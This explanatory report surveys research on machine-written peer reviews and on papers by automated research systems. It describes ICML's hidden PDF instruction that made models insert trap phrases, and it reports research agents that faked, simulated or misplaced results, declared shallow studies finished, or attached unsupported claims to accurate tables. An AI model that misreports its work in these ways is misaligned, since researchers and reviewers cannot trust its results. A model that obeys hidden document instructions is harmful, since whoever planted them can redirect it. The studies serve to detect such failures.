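Several studies have found that automated reviewers are more generous than human reviewers. In the simulations by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found the same tendency in the wording of reviews. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of the 50 reviews that the model Llama wrote of ICLR papers, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

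The ranking of papers matters more than the average score, because a conference could correct for uniformly high scores by raising its acceptance threshold, but not for scores that barely distinguish good papers from bad ones.

The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of ranking. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

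Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and machine-generated review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers. Each paper had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector classed as fully machine-generated. The average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and the average machine-generated score with an AUC of 0.710. This means the human scores ranked an accepted paper and a rejected one in the wrong order about 18% of the time, and the machine-generated scores about 29% of the time.

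Part of this gap probably arises because most reviews at the conference were human, so the human average usually drew on more reviews and was less noisy. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 0.798 and 0.751, a gap less than half the size of the original.

Acceptance is also an imperfect standard. Area chairs read the reviews before deciding, and they may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written. If polish influenced the decisions, a reviewer who was also impressed by it would have a higher AUC. The comparison therefore shows which scores agreed better with the conference's decisions, not which were right. It also does not measure the usefulness of the comments, which some studies rate higher in automated reviews than in human ones.

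### How much automated reviewers agree

A second review is most useful when it adds something missing from the first. Baumann and colleagues used software to measure how similar reviews were. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. Two identical lists have a similarity of 1.

Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for reviews by GPT-5.1 and Claude, even though different companies built the two models. The gap was wider in the sections on weaknesses and questions, at 0.658 for people and 0.835 for the models. The models also repeated themselves across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in as many as 1% of real ICLR reviews.

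Some of this similarity came from the experiment's design, because both models followed the same instructions and detailed format. Among real ICLR reviews of different papers, the difference was much smaller. Average similarity was 0.486 for fully machine-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest.

The scores showed the same pattern as the text. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

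correlation = covariance of the two sets / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

The Pearson correlation between two sets of scores is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

Measured by the correlation between their scores, an automated reviewer agreed with a human about as well as another human did. The correlation between automated and human scores was 0.15, so each accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was 0.14 in the same 60 papers and 0.18 across the whole conference.

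Li and colleagues found much higher correlations with human scores, from 0.40 to 0.59. They averaged several scores for each paper, which reduces noise, and their sample contained only clearly accepted and clearly rejected papers, which are easier to agree on than borderline ones.

The correlation between the two automated reviewers was 0.49, far higher than either figure for individual human reviewers. They might agree because both recognise good papers, but a rough calculation suggests that this is not the main reason. Suppose that human reviewers agree with each other, and with the models, only because they all respond to the same quality in a paper. The correlation between the two models due to that quality would then be

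0.147² / 0.137 ≈ 0.16

where 0.147 is the correlation between models and humans and 0.137 is the correlation between humans. The remaining 0.33 comes from something the models respond to and the human reviewers do not. It could be a real merit that people overlook, or a shared taste in topics or prose. With only 60 papers, the estimate is very uncertain.

### Why more reviewers may not help

Conferences reduce noise by averaging several reviews. How well this works depends on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

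Suppose each reviewer's score differs from the paper's true merit by an error with variance *v*, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The average of *n* reviews then has an error variance of

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

This formula comes from adding *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*, then dividing by *n*². It equals *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*n*. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the error variance levels off at *rv*.

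The rough calculation above gives a plausible value of *r* for automated reviewers. If quality accounts for 0.16 of the variance in a model's scores, error accounts for the other 0.84. The two models share 0.33 of that, so their errors have a correlation of 0.33/0.84, or about 0.4. This treats everything the human reviewers did not respond to as error. With *v* set to 1, the error variance of the average is:

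| Number of reviewers | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.41 |

Three reviewers with independent errors do better than a hundred with correlated errors. Baumann and colleagues argue similarly, in words, that the mistakes of human experts with different backgrounds partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Human referees in the same field also share training and tastes, so the difference is one of degree. The formula applies to any set of related judgements, including the separate pieces of evidence in a safety assessment.

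Averaging reviewers' scores does not reduce a bias they share, such as a liking for polish, and adding reviewers can make that bias more decisive. For example, two equally good papers might be scored by reviewers whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, with one paper getting an extra 0.45 points for its style. With one reviewer per paper, the polished paper would score higher 62% of the time. With ten, it would do so 84% of the time, because averaging leaves less random error to offset the bias.

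## Reviews written by language models, and how their quality is measured

An editor has to decide how far to trust a review, usually without checking each point against the paper. A long review with numbered strengths and weaknesses used to be a fair sign that the reviewer had read the paper carefully, because writing one took real effort. A language model can now produce one in minutes, so polish can mislead editors and authors about reviews just as it can mislead referees about papers.

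### How many reviews models write

The most quoted figure comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text and ran it on the public reviews from ICLR 2026. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) gives the total as 75,800 reviews.

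Pangram trains its detector on human texts paired with versions that a model has written or edited. The distance between the two versions indicates how much the model changed, and the detector uses this to place a new text in one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Emi checked for false alarms by running the detector on reviews from 2022. It labelled none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited.

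Reviews that a person wrote and a model then edited are harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models improve the grammar and flow of reviews from 2017 and earlier without changing the content. Pangram's detector labelled 3.1% of these polished reviews as AI-generated, whereas it detected 98.3% of the reviews that models had written entirely.

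These rates allow a rough correction. Let *x* be the true share of fully generated reviews at ICLR, and suppose that every other reviewer used a model for polishing, which is the worst case. Then

0.983*x* + 0.031(1 − *x*) = 0.21

which gives an *x* of about 0.19. Mislabelled polishing would therefore lower the estimate by only about two percentage points, if real reviewers polish their reviews much as the models in the test did.

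Reviews are harder to classify when a reviewer reads the paper, jots down a few objections and has a model write them up. When Saha and colleagues simulated this, the model expanded notes averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679. They warn that detectors can label such joint work as fully AI-generated. Although a model did write the prose, that label would hide the fact that a person judged the paper.

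Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and Emi argues from this that many reviewers let language models judge the papers for them. But lenient reviewers may use models more, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* notes that earlier analyses found AI-generated reviews to be harsher. The commentary also describes a review that criticised a paper for "too much empty space", probably because the model had failed to read the figures. ICLR used detectors only to pick out suspicious reviews and relied on area chairs to identify the bad ones.

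### A hidden instruction at ICML

ICML 2026 let reviewers and authors choose between two policies. Policy A banned reviewers from using language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe how the ban was enforced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person checked every match.

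The method caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. ICML deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken that policy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but this figure doesn't show how common AI-written reviews are. It excludes Policy B, and the trap mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the form. Reviewers could also avoid the trap, because the method was public for almost the whole review period.

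NeurIPS 2026 also used hidden instructions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, reviewer Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. He objected that the practice treats reviewers as suspects.

### Which measures fluent writing can distort

None of this shows whether the reviews are good. Studies measure their quality in quite different ways, and fluent writing can distort some of these measures more than others.

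Polish can most easily influence an overall rating of a review, because the person or model giving it may be responding to the review's length, organisation or tone. It has less influence on a rating of a single criticism, since the judge has one claim to check against the paper, although good writing can still make a minor point seem important. The measure least affected by polish is whether a review reports an error that an experimenter planted, because the experimenter knows what the error is and good prose cannot make up for missing it.

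### Comparisons of whole reviews

The most favourable results for AI reviews come from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 papers and 134 expert reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before authors send them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality, so the expert reviews were a demanding comparison for the AI reviews.

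Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with the guidelines the experts used and then with instructions written for it and access to web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews without knowing which was which. Former journal editors did the same for a sample.

King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect of reviewing. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) gives the number of comparisons that GPT-5.5 decided in the AI's favour. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) reports that the former editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human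 rate.

Fluent writing could have influenced some of these results. GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the reviews alone, so it could not check whether their criticisms of the paper were true. Blinding offers limited protection, because an editor who has read many machine-written reviews may recognise the style. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the judge was responding to style, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. Fluency is unlikely to produce a lower rate of incorrect claims, so it probably does not explain the whole result.

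A more important limitation is that rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors revise, and tells them not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington also had no list of the papers' real errors, so a review could win every comparison and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can improve papers, and thinks that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the methodology flawed.

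King and Worthington cite two other comparisons, which disagree. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and gave the AI reviews higher marks on five of seven criteria. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, the human reports raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. Good prose can inflate an editor's rating of a report more easily than the points the report raises, which is a reason to take the BMJ Open result seriously. But the two studies also used different models and journals, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

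### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI, another large conference on artificial intelligence, tried AI reviews on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and revised its own draft. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Each AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation, and humans still reviewed every paper.

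Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three: overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

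Committee members did not regard the AI reviews as a substitute for human ones. 46.6% said the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and significance.

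Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, and they had a reason unrelated to prose, since the AI review could not recommend rejecting their paper. Fluency and length may well have raised the ratings for thoroughness, because a reader can judge a review thorough without checking anything in it. They are less likely to explain the ratings on technical errors, because authors know their own papers well. But respondents who liked a review overall may have rated it higher on every criterion.

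### Lenient verdicts on weak papers

A conference also needs reviews that distinguish strong papers from weak ones. In *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers into good, borderline and weak by their scores from human reviewers, then had five models review them. The models gave all three groups similar scores, and overrated borderline and weak papers in particular.

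The text of the machine-written reviews also distinguished poorly between good and weak papers. Li and colleagues used software to count the scientific concepts in each review's section on weaknesses. For ICLR 2025, human reviewers mentioned an average of 9.1 concepts for good papers and 13.7 for weak ones, while GPT-4o mentioned 3.7 for good papers and 3.9 for weak ones. GPT-4o's section on strengths was also about equally full for both groups.

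Human scores defined the groups, so human reviews were bound to track them better. The models are also old, but some newer ones are still lenient. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted less than 25% of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly every paper, while the more recent o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The comparison with the conference's own rate is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of its submissions. The models also had no target acceptance rate, and giving them one might have made them stricter.

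### AI reviewers and AI authors at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 then went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers.

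All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had adjusted to match human scores on earlier ICLR papers. Even so, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.2. *Research Analysis*, which uses the conference's data, found that the highest and lowest AI scores differed by three points or more for 49% of papers.

On the 79 papers that experts also reviewed, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' scores by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Most of Gemini's gap must have come from scoring papers too high, since these papers had already done well with the AI reviewers. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 each from GPT-5 and Claude to be sent to the experts.

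Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable results. The AI reviewers did catch some real problems. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one reviewer found a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

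Polish may have contributed to Gemini's favorable reviews, but there were no rougher versions of the papers to compare. GPT-5 reviewed the same papers less favorably, so fluent writing does not earn a good review from every automated reviewer. The experts saw only papers that the models had scored highly, so the conference results cannot show how many good papers the models rejected.

### Ratings of single criticisms

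Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, divided reviews into separate criticisms and had scientists rate each one. They chose 82 papers with public human reviews from Nature and related journals. Three AI reviewers reviewed the originally submitted versions. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files, run the code and search the web, and could make at most five criticisms per paper.

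Forty-five scientists with suitable expertise spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then judged whether there was sufficient evidence for those with at least some significance. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Sufficient evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
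|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the top-rated human on the combined measure in the last column, and the other two models did about as well as that person. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct.

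The combined measure favours short reviews, though. The models had instructions to report only significant problems, while human reviewers made nearly nine criticisms on average, including minor ones. Pointing out a typo lowers a reviewer's average but does not make the review worse. Criticisms from the top-rated humans received full marks 544 times, compared with 259 times for those from GPT-5.2. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's at least as good as the top-rated human's 48.6% of the time.

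The rating sheets labelled the AI reviews, so the scientists knew which ones they were. Each AI criticism also came with quotations, each explained in a paragraph, while the human criticisms appeared as originally written. That format could also easily have raised the ratings for evidence, and perhaps those for significance, on which two scientists rating the same criticism agreed only 59.9% of the time.

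Correctness is the hardest of the three to improve through presentation, and all three models were less often correct than the top-rated human. King and Worthington found the opposite, but they used a newer model and different human reviewers. Ratings of correctness are also noisy. Pairs of scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they considered most criticisms correct.

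The scientists' comments show that a well-presented criticism can be wrong. Claude faulted a study of air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation for doing that. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for withholding details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. An editor from another field could find either criticism convincing. The scientists' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the models did not know what was normal in a field.

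The models also did useful work that human reviewers often skip. GPT-5.2 compared a formula in a quantum physics paper with the authors' code and showed that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism said they did not regularly read code because it took too long.

### Planted errors and false alarms

To test the AAAI system on known errors, Biswas and colleagues had a language model alter accepted papers from the previous year's conference, making 783 altered papers with one planted error each. The system reviewed every altered paper, and another model judged whether the review had identified the error. For comparison, they generated reviews from a single prompt, without the system's five stages.

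| Where the error was | Altered papers | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (such as the problem the paper sets out to solve) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Reviews from a single prompt missed far more errors than those from the full system, but a reader could not have learned this from the prose, since the two were presumably about equally fluent. The full system also lost some errors it had already found. Its significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews.

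Medical referees reported only a quarter to a third of the major errors planted in manuscripts, but each manuscript contained many errors, so the figures don't show that the AAAI system is better. The AAAI errors may also have been easier for a machine to find, because a model invented them. FLAWS, another benchmark, contains 713 errors that each invalidate a claim in a paper, but models only have to locate the error, not write a full review.

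Long reviews have an advantage in these tests, because a reviewer who makes fifty complaints is more likely to hit the planted error than one who makes five. The tests therefore need to count false alarms too. Kim and colleagues built a similar benchmark using real criticisms. It measures the share of a model's criticisms that are correct, significant and well supported, and the share of the best human criticisms that the model also makes. GPT-5.4 scored 94% on the first measure and 27% on the second, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71% and 39%. When GPT-5.4 could make up to fifteen criticisms instead of five, its second score rose to 42% and its first stayed at about 95%.

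This benchmark uses another model to judge which criticisms are good, so polish could affect the first score. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed criticisms as one of that model's failings.

False alarms matter a lot when most papers are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a fatal error and an AI reviewer detects the error in 64 of them. If it also reports a fatal error in 5% of the 900 sound papers, 59% of its alarms are right. If it does so in 20% of them, only 26% are right, even though it has found the same 64 errors. A planted-error test could measure the false-alarm rate by including the unaltered papers and asking experts to check every serious error the AI reviewer reports in them.

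## Papers written by automated research systems, compared with the experiments behind them

The errors that experimenters plant may not resemble the ones authors make on their own. Papers by automated research systems offer more natural errors to study. Such a system normally leaves behind its code, logs and result files, so anyone with access to them can compare the paper with what the system did. Several groups did so in 2026, and many of the mismatches they found could not be seen in the manuscript.

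### From idea to manuscript

FARS, which wrote one of the two papers in the IEEE Access test, is a useful example because its developers at Analemma documented each step. In *FARS* (2026), Tang, Sun and colleagues describe the system's four stages: ideation, planning, experiment and writing. Each stage has its own agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. The stages pass files to each other through a shared workspace.

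In the ideation stage, agents read papers, propose hypotheses and criticise them until one passes an automated review. If proposals keep failing, the system continues with the best draft. A paper can therefore be based on an idea that failed the system's own review, and readers couldn't tell this from its introduction.

A planning agent then turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, including tests of the baselines (existing methods that the new one has to beat). Problems arise when the plan is too ambitious. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) inspected the files behind 117 machine-written papers. In 24% of them, the experiments the agent ran did not match its plan or the manuscript. For instance, a plan might name a baseline that never appears in the code.

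The code may also differ from the method in the paper. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) describes a submission to Agents4Science, the conference for AI-written papers, that reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. The paper defined success as reaching a goal within a limited number of steps, but the evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 and never counted successes. The noise made the invented result look more careful, because "± 4.5" looks like the spread of repeated measurements.

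Some experiments never run, often because the system can't find the data. Another Agents4Science submission reported a 15–30% improvement over existing methods on real datasets. Its code contained no such comparison, only a typed-in list of scores and a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Tang and colleagues note that models left to run a long study tend to try everything at once and mark the study finished after a shallow attempt. FARS therefore gives its agents one experiment at a time, and ordinary software checks that the output is complete.

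Once the results are in, a FARS analysis agent decides which claims they support, and a separate agent writes the text. This separation is meant to stop the writing agent from adding unsupported claims. It only partly works, since human reviewers complained of overinterpreted results in 17.7% of their reviews of FARS papers.

The numbers in a manuscript can differ from the recorded results. FARS checks its numbers against the result files, but Chen and colleagues found that one of its papers reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the file recorded 2.2.

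An accurate table is a poor reason to trust the text around it, as a single case in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) shows. In a September 2026 session, Anthropic's model Fable 5 was helping to prepare that same paper when it presented accurate tables from the experiment alongside three unsupported claims about how the study worked. The author found the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account.

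### How many results the code supports

Chen and colleagues built FabScore to measure how often the results in a paper disagree with its code. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists the numerical results and figure labels in a paper. It looks for each one in the code and logs, and runs the code if reading is not enough. It then marks each one as verified, unverifiable or fabricated.

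A result counts as "fabricated" if the data, procedure or value reported in the paper differs from what the code uses or produces, even if the cause is an honest bug. To test the tool, human experts examined the 144 fabrications it reported in 30 papers and confirmed 142. They did not look for fabrications it had missed, so the true fabrication rates could be higher.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers from five sources. Two of the sources were older systems: the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, and MLR-Agent, which ran on 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

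| Source | Papers | Results checked | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
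| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Overall, 21.2% of the results were fabricated in this sense. Most of these cases involved the procedure, and the commonest fault was a simulated or typed-in value standing in for part of the experiment. (Chen and colleagues' text names MLR-Agent as the source with the highest rate, but the shares in their own chart put the rejected Agents4Science submissions slightly higher.)

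Agents4Science reviewers favoured the more reliable papers, but 16 of the 27 papers they accepted still contained at least one fabrication. In the accepted papers, 11.7% of results were fabricated, compared with 53.6% in the rejected ones. These figures exaggerate the difference because FabScore could not check most of the results in the accepted papers. Among the results it could check, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

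The AI reviewers at that conference raised concerns about 142 of the 1,027 fabricated results, or 13.8%. They flagged fabricated data most often, at 51.9%, and fabricated procedures least often, at 10.2%. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% noticed that the paper contradicted itself and 4.1% compared the text with the code. If a script invents measurements that are consistent with each other, a reviewer who looks only for contradictions won't find any.

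The 13.8% figure somewhat understates how well the reviewers did. The fabrications were concentrated in 38 papers, an average of 27 each, and one bad script can produce a whole table of them. A reviewer who found just one might have had enough reason to reject the paper.

FARS, the newest system in the comparison, had by far the lowest rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more elaborate design explain this. However, FabScore only tests whether results match the code, and a system can accurately report a badly designed experiment.

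### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that when a number in a paper has no support, the model made it up. The test took place in October 2026 on a benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, for which nine agents had each written follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An automated judge running GPT-6 Astra inspected every follow-up and its files, and 21 of the 135 passed its integrity check.

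The judge's reasons suggest that misreporting was more common than invention. Papers failed criteria on matching the code 52% of the time and criteria on matching their numbers to recorded outputs 38% of the time, but they failed the criterion against typed-in values only 1% of the time. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

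Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions. After they set aside numbers that were settings or extraction errors, 158 had proper support and 53 did not. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were missing. After adjustment for how the team had sampled the numbers, about four in five unsupported numbers were real results reported in the wrong place.

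One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that score belonged to the baseline. Another gave the overhead of a quantum circuit as 1.57, a figure that matched only a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Misplaced numbers may be harder for a referee to notice than invented ones, because many come from real experiments on the same problem and are plausible in size. They can be as damaging, since a paper that gives the baseline's score to the new method has no evidence for its main claim.

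These results differ from FabScore's, where typed-in and simulated values were the most common fault. Newer models may have moved from inventing results to misreporting them. But the tasks, judges and definitions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The agents also differed widely in how often they passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six, including Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed on none. The judge also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so it had ranked its own model first. To check this result, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions. It also ranked OpenAI's agents highest, but it passed 12 of the 30, while the original judge had passed 6. The ranking of companies therefore looks more reliable than any particular pass rate.

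Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote software that links numbers in a paper to the result files, and it confirmed 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Part of the gap is probably because GPT-6 Astra's files are easier for the software to read, though the researchers attribute it to how traceable the numbers are instead. By their own figures, the software finds only about a third of all traceable numbers on average. But if it confirms 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and is right 92% of the time, it must find at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers.

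### One accepted workshop paper

The best-known success of automated research is a paper written by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana. Its developers described the system in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026. The system's second version wrote three manuscripts that entered blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

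A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, often for early or modest results. This one accepted about 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted roughly 32%. If each of the three manuscripts had had the average submission's 70% chance, the probability of at least one success would have been

1 − (1 − 0.7)³ = 0.97

or 97%. Even manuscripts with only a 30% chance each would have produced at least one success 66% of the time. One acceptance out of three is actually below the workshop's average, although with so few papers that could easily be bad luck.

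The acceptance showed that a machine could write a paper that passed for ordinary workshop research, but it is much weaker evidence that the system reliably does good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out a more general problem with this kind of evidence. A developer can easily generate and submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

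Other assessments of the system were less favorable. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, Beel and colleagues evaluated an earlier version in 2025 and found invented numerical results and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions. Tang and colleagues later ran an automated reviewer on three papers that the developers had released from the second version, and it gave them an average score of 2.40 out of 10. Those systems are now old, and both results are mainly of historical interest.

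### Reviewers who could open the files

Humans have reviewed FARS much more thoroughly. Its first public run lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers on AI topics, at about $1,120 each. Its developers published all of them, including the weak ones, along with the plans, code, logs and results. These papers are therefore a far better sample of what a system normally produces than three chosen manuscripts.

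Tang and colleagues recruited volunteer reviewers through social media and selected 88 of the 583 applicants. Between March 21 and April 12, 2026, 55 of them completed 282 usable reviews of 140 papers. The reviewers had access to the artifacts and knew that a machine had written the papers. Tang and colleagues required them to check the manuscript against the code, logs and raw outputs, and told them not to penalise a paper for being short or for reporting a negative result.

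Reviewers gave overall ratings of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the acceptance threshold. The average was 3.17. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10, and 17.7% gave a 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or more reviews, just 2 averaged 6.

| | Average score out of 4 | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 2.46 | 0.451 |
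| Soundness | 2.15 | 0.652 |
| Contribution | 2.00 | 0.743 |

The papers scored highest on presentation, but presentation was the weakest predictor of the overall rating. On its own, it explains about 20% of the variation in ratings, compared with 55% for contribution. If polish had strongly influenced these reviewers, presentation would probably have predicted the overall rating better, and the overall ratings would probably have been higher. Tang and colleagues conclude that polish is not the main bottleneck for FARS, and their data support that.

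The correlations are weaker evidence about how much polish sways reviewers. One system wrote all the papers, so they probably varied less in polish than papers by different human authors do. If every paper were equally polished, presentation could not predict the rating, however much reviewers cared about it. The same reviewers also gave all four scores. A reviewer impressed by a fluent paper might raise its soundness and contribution scores, and the effect of polish would then appear in the table as an effect of substance.

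The study also had no group of reviewers who saw only the manuscripts, so it cannot show how much the artifacts affected reviewers' judgments. The review was not fully independent, because FARS's developers designed it and two of them are listed as reviewers. But developers have reason to want high scores for their own system, which makes the low scores more believable.

Access to the files seems to have revealed problems. Reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers. Many more reviews, 44%, described at least one such problem, according to a language model's classification of their text.

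| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that also recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as a confounded comparison | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Methods or baselines that did not exist as described | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
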